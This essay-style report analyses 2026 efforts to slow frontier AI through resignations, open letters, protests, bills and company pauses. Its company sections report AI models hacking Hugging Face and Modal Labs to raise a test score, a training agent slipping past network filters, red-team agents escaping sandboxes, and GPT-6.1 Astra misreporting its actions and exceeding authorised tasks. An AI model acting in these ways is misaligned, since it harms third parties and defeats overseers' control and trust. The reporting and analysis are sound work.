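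In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on new models, also resigned. In an essay for The Atlantic he called the company's culture broken and said frontier developers should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its safety practices and already paused training or held back models when it needed to. It had scrapped the release of a new model that week, after its researchers raised safety concerns during testing. The essay came too late to have caused that decision, so the decision is better evidence of what employees can achieve by staying than of what they can achieve by resigning.

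### Should a worried employee quit?

Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. People who agree about the danger give very different answers.

Some people think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, even if refusing makes no difference. They would say Rotblat was right to leave Los Alamos, even though the bomb project didn't need him. On this view, an engineer can't excuse her work by saying someone else would do it, just as a getaway driver can't excuse his by saying the robbers had another driver ready. The argument is strongest against people who make models more capable. It is weaker against people who only look for dangerous faults in them, unless their work mainly makes a reckless company look responsible.

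People who judge resignations by their effects usually start with replaceability. Employers can replace most workers who quit, so the direct effect of most resignations is tiny. The direct effect of Coxon's may even have been harmful, because he left safety work. He had moved from pre-training to safety research a week before he resigned, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

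But replaceability also weakens the case for staying. If the next person would do the same work equally well, an engineer achieves little by keeping her job. To justify staying, she has to believe she would act differently from her replacement, for example by refusing to approve an unsafe release.

That belief is most plausible for people with some authority. When worried employees leave, the company tends to replace them with less worried ones. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are deeply concerned and half of them resign. If only a tenth of their replacements share the concern, the number falls to 55. The next internal petition would have about half as many likely supporters. The people who left also can no longer see what the company is doing.

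Influence from inside also has limits. Robinson closely followed every major release as part of his job, and he still concluded that OpenAI was not taking enough care. An employee who plans to speak up at the decisive moment may make small compromises for years first, or the moment may pass without anyone noticing. A few days before Robinson's resignation became public, OpenAI also dismissed three researchers over leaks of sensitive information, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). Whether or not those dismissals were justified, they show employees that speaking to outsiders can end their influence at once.

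Public testimony is the best reason to quit. Outsiders can reasonably discount a warning from someone who profits when people think AI is powerful, and giving up shares partly removes that suspicion. Coxon's posts reached more people in a day than most researchers reach in a career. They also entered politics almost at once, when Senator Bernie Sanders seized on the admission that AI "could threaten the future of humanity" (Fortune, 2026).

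However, his case is a poor guide to what the next person should expect. Leike was far more senior but drew a small fraction of the attention, and attention to Sharma's letter soon faded. A better comparison for an employee thinking of resigning is everyone who has quit in public, including those who were soon forgotten. Further resignations will probably also draw less attention unless they reveal new facts.

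The testimony can also backfire. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by Coxon's resignation. Members of the public may find it hard to trust someone who puts the chance of killing everyone above 10% and keeps working at the company. Yet Hubinger's agreement was valuable because he still worked at Anthropic, so the company could not dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. His reply also confirmed that Coxon was describing a common view inside the company. Coxon's resignation had far more effect because some of his colleagues stayed and said he was right.

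Besides quitting or staying silently, employees could also promise to stop work on more capable models if, say, two-thirds of the researchers at all the leading companies made the same promise. Nobody would be alone in giving up a salary, and a rival could not simply hire the people who stopped. An organiser could keep the names secret until enough people had joined, which would protect those who now sign anonymously.

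The 2023 letter showed that nearly all of a company's employees can make a joint commitment within days. But those employees wanted to save their jobs and shares, and this promise would put both at risk. It might also fall outside the laws that protect strikes, which mostly concern pay and working conditions. The 1,300 people who signed Pacing the Frontier would be the natural people to ask, and their answers would show how many would make a sacrifice to slow AI down.

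## Public campaigns, protests and open letters

People outside the AI companies cannot withhold their labour, but they can try to convince the companies, shame them, or get legislators to overrule them. Their best-known attempt was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

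No developer paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Musk launched xAI in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing the company's existing plans, so his statement is not evidence that the campaign succeeded.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it. The statement contained no specific demands, which probably helps explain why they could sign it.

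Company leaders have been less willing to sign appeals that would bind them. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign a September 2025 call for international "red lines", such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports that some senior employees of their companies did sign, along with ten Nobel laureates. The call left governments to decide where the lines should be, but said they should be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer expected American opposition to prevent this. In October 2026 scientists were still asking for an international body to oversee advanced AI.

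In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, this time asking for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 1,500 people had signed when BetaKit published *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call to ban superintelligence development*. CyberScoop lists signers as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. That range makes it harder to dismiss the demand as partisan, but few of the signers had any direct say in what an AI company trains.

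Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a month earlier. The book became a New York Times bestseller and brought MIRI's case for an international halt to people who don't read technical papers. Sales are little evidence of its effect on opinion, and the Harvard study tested a talk by Soares on people who had chosen to attend. Because the English edition came out everywhere at once, there is no obvious comparison group. Translations offer a better chance to measure the book's effect, since pollsters could compare countries where it has just come out with similar countries where it hasn't yet.

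### Hunger strikes and marches

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to stop. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that Trazzi fainted and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors, while the other two carried on. Neither company agreed to the strikers' demands.

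Trazzi's request for a conditional promise was sensible. A company gives up little by making one, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies may hold back once each expects the others to. Hassabis called for some kind of slowdown four months later, but there is no public sign that the strike influenced him.

Marches in London have grown since the summer of 2025, when a protest attracted a few dozen people. The next, in February 2026, had about 300 people at its peak and 500 over the whole day by its organisers' count, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) puts a march on 21 November at roughly 1,000, while Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports "hundreds". Hundreds of people marched to Downing Street on 5 December.

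The February marchers wanted the heads of the leading companies to support a pause publicly. By mid-September Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all backed a slower pace, which is close to what the marchers had asked for. But according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei said he acted because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He did not include the march among his reasons, though it may have contributed to his decision. He also proposed pacing development rather than halting it.

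The organisers disagree about how broad the movement should be. PauseAI organised the November march and wants a pause in frontier AI development. Pull the Plug, whose founders include a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, organised the December march and wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK among the backers, and opponents of local data centers came from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff.

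A broad coalition should be able to draw more marchers, though on these rough counts the narrower march was at least as large. A government can also more easily satisfy most of a broad coalition without addressing the danger that worries the rest. For example, blocking a data center in Devon would please many of the marchers but do very little to slow a training run in Texas.

### The appeals of autumn 2026

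In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the 3 September letter mentioned earlier, Bores, Gounardes and other state legislators called for a pacing framework that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. They also wanted laws, but thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

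Nine days later Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, which would supply much of the verification the legislators wanted. But Jacob Coxon had resigned in the meantime, and the Hugging Face attack was still recent, so it is impossible to tell how much the letter influenced the proposal. The companies also had a legal reason to hesitate, because Holland & Knight sees the same antitrust problem in pacing agreements that Alaga and Schuett saw in coordinated pauses.

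The next appeal came on 13 October, when around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for testing AI systems capable of hacking, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They wanted developers to keep such models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and to report serious incidents to a registry that would eventually become public. A month earlier, six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord with no formal means of enforcement, which the scientists considered inadequate.

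Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. That is a reasonable objection to using them as evidence that AI will escape human control, but a weak objection to the letter's demands. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a Russian news report, describes those demands as practical controls such as isolated test environments, restricted tool access, and audit logs. Someone who blames bad engineering has good reason to want all of them. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, objected instead that the EU's AI Act already deals with rogue systems.

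### Persuade, shame or outvote

These campaigns differ over whose minds need to change. Letters signed by famous scientists rely on the signers' authority, and street campaigners also appeal to it. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers to defer to experts, admit uncertainty, stay out of party politics, show emotion and never hide how worried they are. Some policy groups tone down their views to stay credible, and PauseAI argues that if everyone did so, nobody would state the full danger.

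The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who thinks politeness has failed, argued in 2023 that a moral backlash could slow AI more than formal regulation by making AI research as disreputable as arms dealing. He predicted that talented people would leave for cybersecurity or computer games, where they could earn well without shame. Investors would drop AI to protect their reputations, and then suppliers, landlords and banks would avoid it too. He thinks AI researchers are unusually vulnerable to stigma because they are used to admiration, unlike scientists in fields that have been controversial for decades. He also argued that stigma would make treaties easier, as public horror at poison gas did after the First World War.

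More recently, Miller has argued that campaigners must condemn the people building AI as well as the technology. He says parents who thought someone was threatening their children would not limit themselves to technical criticism, so people who claim to fear extinction but stay friendly with AI developers seem insincere. He would accept developers again if they left and spoke out against their former employers.

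Other people worried about AI accept only part of this. One reply is that campaigners should call the work evil but not the people who do it, because people branded evil have little reason to keep listening or to change course gradually. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people the tactic is meant to deter, said it made him less inclined to talk to those who use it, especially when they drew comparisons with Nazis. He also thought radicals often delay the causes they support. Miller answers that a decade of friendly conversation has not slowed the companies.

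Both sides are guessing about how developers would respond. Stigma would tend to drive out the people who care most about others' disapproval and leave the companies staffed by people who care less about it. To work, it would need to spread far beyond the AI safety community, because an engineer whose friends all admire her work can ignore disapproval from strangers. Economists could look for its effects in recruitment. If stigma were working, frontier developers would have to raise pay faster than other software companies to attract equally good applicants, and more graduates would turn down their offers.

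Mass campaigns try to persuade voters, most of whom already agree that governments should do more about AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites a survey from early 2026, before that summer's incidents, in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. A march may therefore do more to convince politicians that people will vote on the issue than to change voters' opinions.

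Radical groups may help moderate ones by making them look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Participants read about invented groups in the animal rights or climate movement. When one group used radical tactics such as destroying property, support for a more moderate group rose. A radical agenda without radical tactics had no such effect. If this carries over to AI, a demand for a total ban on superintelligence would not by itself make a milder bill more popular. However, the experiments measured what people thought after reading a short text, and a real act of sabotage might turn the public against everyone involved.

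### What the research on protest has found

In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues used rainfall to estimate the effects of the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Comparing places with and without protests is misleading, because people protest where opinion is already moving their way, but rain kept people at home in some places for reasons unrelated to politics. Where it stayed dry, the local movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought well over one additional Republican vote.

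Whether a protest helps or hurts its cause can depend on its tactics. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the 1960s and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about two percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. Using differences in rainfall to isolate the effect of the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968, he estimated that they moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 points.

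Rain is an imperfect substitute for random assignment, since weather can affect politics in other ways than through rally turnout. Researchers also study famous movements more often than forgotten ones. The larger problem for AI campaigners is scale. Hundreds of thousands of people joined the Tea Party rallies, in hundreds of towns, and they could punish their own representatives at the next election. A protest of a thousand people in London is far smaller, and the protesters can't vote out the chief executive of an American AI company. The election also came 19 months after the Tea Party rallies, and at the pace of AI development in 2026, several generations of models could appear in that time.

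Experiments on legislators may be more relevant to a small movement. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would receive calls from constituents about a school anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. That is a large effect for a cheap method, but no powerful industry stood to lose from the bill.

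### Tracing influence on the bills in Congress

By December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
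| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government-set safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards slowing AI. It would let the government require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed.

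The sponsors' own statements are the easiest evidence to collect on what produced these bills, and none of the three sponsors cited here mentions a march, a hunger strike or the book. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had moved her to support an earlier version of her bill, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Beyer cites recent AI incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Schiff credits experts and industry executives, and mentions AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

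Company employees receive the most explicit credit. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, announces a smaller bill that "responds directly" to Pacing the Frontier, the employees' July statement. The bill would have federal evaluators track how much AI research the companies' own models are doing. That information would help a government that later wanted to slow the research, but the bill itself would not slow it.

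Sponsors' statements are biased evidence of who influenced them, because a politician gains more from quoting a Nobel laureate than from quoting a protester. Protesters may therefore have more influence than these statements suggest. Some of the experts are also campaigners. Hinton and Bengio signed most of the open letters, and in November Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's warnings when he renewed his call for a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reports. Schiff writes that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years. Those conversations may have prepared him to act when the incidents happened, much as Szilard's had prepared Gregory Breit before the fall of France.

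Dates can rule out some explanations. Schiff published his essay five days after Coxon's resignation, so the resignation could have influenced it. But the SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their outline two days before the November march, so the march can't have prompted it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor* that the FRONTIER Act came out of a 269-page draft released on 4 June. Work on it had therefore begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened two days before the act reached Congress on 23 July.

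The campaigners' most plausible victory is a change in how the bills treat state laws. The June draft, by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO union federation and other groups objected at once. On 16 September a coalition including Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute sent the Senate a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). It demanded binding standards set by government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. By December all three bills gave states that freedom, and the SAFE AI Act met all three demands.

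The campaigners had named a specific change, and the same sponsor later made it. One supporter of the July version, quoted by Capitol Releases, credited civil society advocates, among others, with improving it. But a good rival explanation is that Trahan no longer needed to compromise. Overriding state laws was mainly Obernolte's aim, and she had accepted it to get a bipartisan bill. In November the Democrats won control of Congress, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. Interviews with Trahan's staff, or dated drafts showing when the clause disappeared, could help settle the matter.

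Campaigners could get better evidence by running randomized trials. Instead of holding another march in London, they could list 40 similar towns, march in 20 chosen at random, and poll all 40 before and after. They could also repeat the Michigan experiment in the House of Representatives by asking constituents to call a random half of its 435 members about the SAFE AI Act. By the formula used earlier for the trial on researchers, detecting a rise in co-sponsorship from 20% without calls to 32% with them would take about 206 members per group, so the House is just large enough. Detecting an effect of five points would take five times as many members as the House has. As in the trial on researchers, the calls could also influence the comparison group, since members talk to each other and follow their party leaders.

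## Companies that delayed or paused AI training in 2026

While Congress considered its bills, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily held back some of their most advanced work. Both companies kept developing AI but paused pre-training, the release of finished models, or reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score.

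| | What stopped | What went on | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet |
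| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Work on more capable successors | Release cancelled | The model misled users and exceeded its instructions |
| Anthropic, winter | Pre-training of the next frontier model | Sales of existing models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic, new rule | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety research | 14 days per model | A first step towards a speed limit |

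### OpenAI's pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI first paused after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios reports that the models had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a hacking test. According to OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy, and it tightened the restrictions again.

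During those weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. That pause was over by 18 August, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. Ten days later, OpenAI began training a more powerful model, but it is unclear whether this was the postponed run.

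Some of the new rules will slow OpenAI for much longer than two weeks. Automated monitors now watch models during training, and staff have to pause the run if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that monitored work takes roughly 20% more computing power. With a fixed supply of chips, the company could do about 17% less of that work.

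The second pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, an AI agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried other search engines and eventually found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI abandoned that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and tested its defences.

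OpenAI's tests showed that it had good reason to pause training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

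On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Reporter.gr) adds that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing long tasks without help. OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. The cancellation didn't necessarily slow work on the next model.

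### Anthropic's postponed model

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November in the second of two essays called "We Must Pace the Frontier". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

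Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei also introduced a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is intended to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would make a much larger difference than a 14-day wait. If a company finishes a better model every three months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of this research for about 15% of the time, and a 60-day wait keeps it out for two-thirds. With a 90-day wait, the next model would be almost finished before the current one could help with it.

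Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pre-training begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The best evidence of the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something.

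Anthropic had already held back a finished model for much longer. In an October post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote that the company withheld Mythos from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The November delay, by contrast, postponed the creation of a new model.

### What the executives want

Both companies had called for a way to slow AI development before they slowed any training. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, OpenAI followed within days, proposing an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up. Both companies expected AI to do a growing share of the research that produces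 new AI.

The same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airliners, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He wanted outside experts to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that might speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He added that later systems might be more like nuclear materials than aircraft, and might need stricter rules.

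By September, Amodei wanted AI itself to advance more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises the first of his two essays on pacing. He warned that within six to 12 months, AI agents with bad goals could take over large computer networks and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His three steps were the outside evaluators mentioned earlier, an agreement between companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then a global agreement between governments. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

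In his November essay, he still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. A campaigner would need to know this to choose the right argument. If fear of China holds Amodei back, a treaty that China demonstrably obeyed could change his mind. If he would still refuse because he trusts Anthropic to build AI safely, the campaigner would have to persuade him that it can't. Thezvi finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he believes Anthropic can do this, or of how he would notice if he were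 wrong.

OpenAI's leaders want limits based on how capable a model is. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring this by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures he published for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own computer code:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text | What OpenAI associates with it |
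|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Expected further "transformative capabilities" |

(The probabilities are geometric averages and assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.) Developers would promise not to go below an agreed level until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Pachocki gives the example of a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

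Pachocki concedes that a model can become more capable through step-by-step reasoning without its perplexity falling. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore allow a company to continue reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused in August because it thought models at that stage were getting too dangerous for its safeguards. The other measurements he proposed would have to close this serious gap. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), his proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

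Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence can become, even if its goals are perfectly aligned, because a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it.

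OpenAI's proposal concedes more in principle than Amodei's, because it accepts that some AI systems should not exist yet even if their makers have solved alignment. In practice, it commits OpenAI to very little. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language comparison of the two plans, notes that OpenAI's relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. OpenAI's plan also doesn't say where the first limit would be or what would happen to a company that broke it, whereas Amodei wants the law to decide.

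### What caused the delays

Security incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. The company restricted its models immediately after the July attack, before its employees signed Pacing the Frontier and well before Jacob Coxon resigned. Axios reports that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. The September pause began with another breach.

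But OpenAI could have closed the gap and restarted most of its work within days, since reaching a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into two companies. By then Coxon had resigned and Altman had backed a slower pace, which may have made a longer pause easier to choose. OpenAI gave a technical reason, that its argument for the safety of these models had assumed they could not reach the internet. One failure therefore cast doubt on every similar run. The company had also paused for two weeks in the summer, before most of the outside pressure, so it might well have paused in September without that pressure.

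OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in safety tests. It announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when it would have wanted a new product to show. The timing counts against a publicity motive. But customers don't want a model that misreports its own work, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold it.

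Anthropic's delay is harder to explain, because Amodei said that no security incident or specific concern had prompted it. The November elections cannot have caused it, because the prospectus shows that the company had decided on the delay by 26 October. However, the Democrats' victory may help explain why Amodei published a plan for legislation when he did.

Staff pressure is a plausible cause of the delay, since Anthropic seems to have postponed its next model within weeks of Coxon's resignation and the calls for a pause that followed. Amodei had also just told the whole industry to slow down, and would have looked hypocritical if Anthropic had not done so. However, the reason given in the prospectus was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from theft. A company would want to do that even if it cared only about profit.

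The White House gave Anthropic little reason to slow down. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But state governments and public opinion pushed for a slowdown, and in its comments on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI promised to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide rules. That pressure is hard to connect to any particular delay.

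Some critics see a marketing motive in the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, 11 days after they began trading. The rise is poor evidence that the announcement made the company more valuable. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing about the announcement, notes that a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced index funds to buy its shares. The prospectus had also listed the delay among the risks to the business a month earlier, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented it to attract investors.

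None of these events shows that an argument alone stopped a training run. But years of argument about AI risk probably affected how the companies reacted to the incidents. OpenAI already had a safety policy that defined "Critical" hacking ability, and staff whose job was to test for it. A company without either might have treated Astra's hacking skill as a selling point. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing how companies with and without such policies respond to similar incidents. They would need the companies to report incidents in the same way, which no American law requires yet.

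### Who would benefit from the rules

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argues that when only companies with large legal teams can follow the rules, those companies get to write them and shut everyone else out. He also objects that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who could switch it off.

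Amodei's June essay partly answers both objections. The tests would apply only to models that use more than a set amount of computing power, so most start-ups would probably escape them. The regulator could act only against the four dangers he listed, and there would be protections against political favouritism. The complaint is still fair in one respect, because a new company that wanted to build frontier models would face higher costs than Anthropic did when it started.

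Other parts of his plan would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that obeying a federal law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits. The waiting period would also most hurt the company with the best model, because a rival could use the time to catch up. But if every leading company had to wait, Anthropic could keep its position while spending less.

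OpenAI's proposal is more vulnerable to Le Pogam's criticism. The companies would agree on the limits themselves, and OpenAI's preferred measure comes from tests on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat them.

Thezvi worries more about whether the rules would work than about who would profit, because a reckless company could meet a requirement for risk reports with documents that reveal little. He adds that Anthropic itself has written one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another for its real decisions.

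A rule can be good for both Anthropic and the world. Car safety standards may benefit car makers by keeping out cheap competitors and can still save lives. A company's motive matters more for the details, such as who sets the limit and who can grant exemptions, because a self-interested company can weaken those details without attracting much attention.

### Whether rivals slowed down too

Musk and Hassabis also backed a slower pace in September, but there is much less sign that SpaceX or Google acted on it. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of AI coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process Amodei wants to slow.

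A model released in November may have finished pre-training months earlier, so Google could have slowed its training since September without a visible gap in its releases yet. Any such gap should appear during 2027. In their reports on Anthropic's delay, ABC News and Lotz mention no pause at any company except OpenAI.

In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggested that Meta was moving in the opposite direction from OpenAI. But a headline is weak evidence, and some of Meta's AI staff had signed Pacing the Frontier a few weeks earlier. Musk's endorsement in September was a change for SpaceX, which had stayed out of the July statement, but it did not by itself delay a training run.

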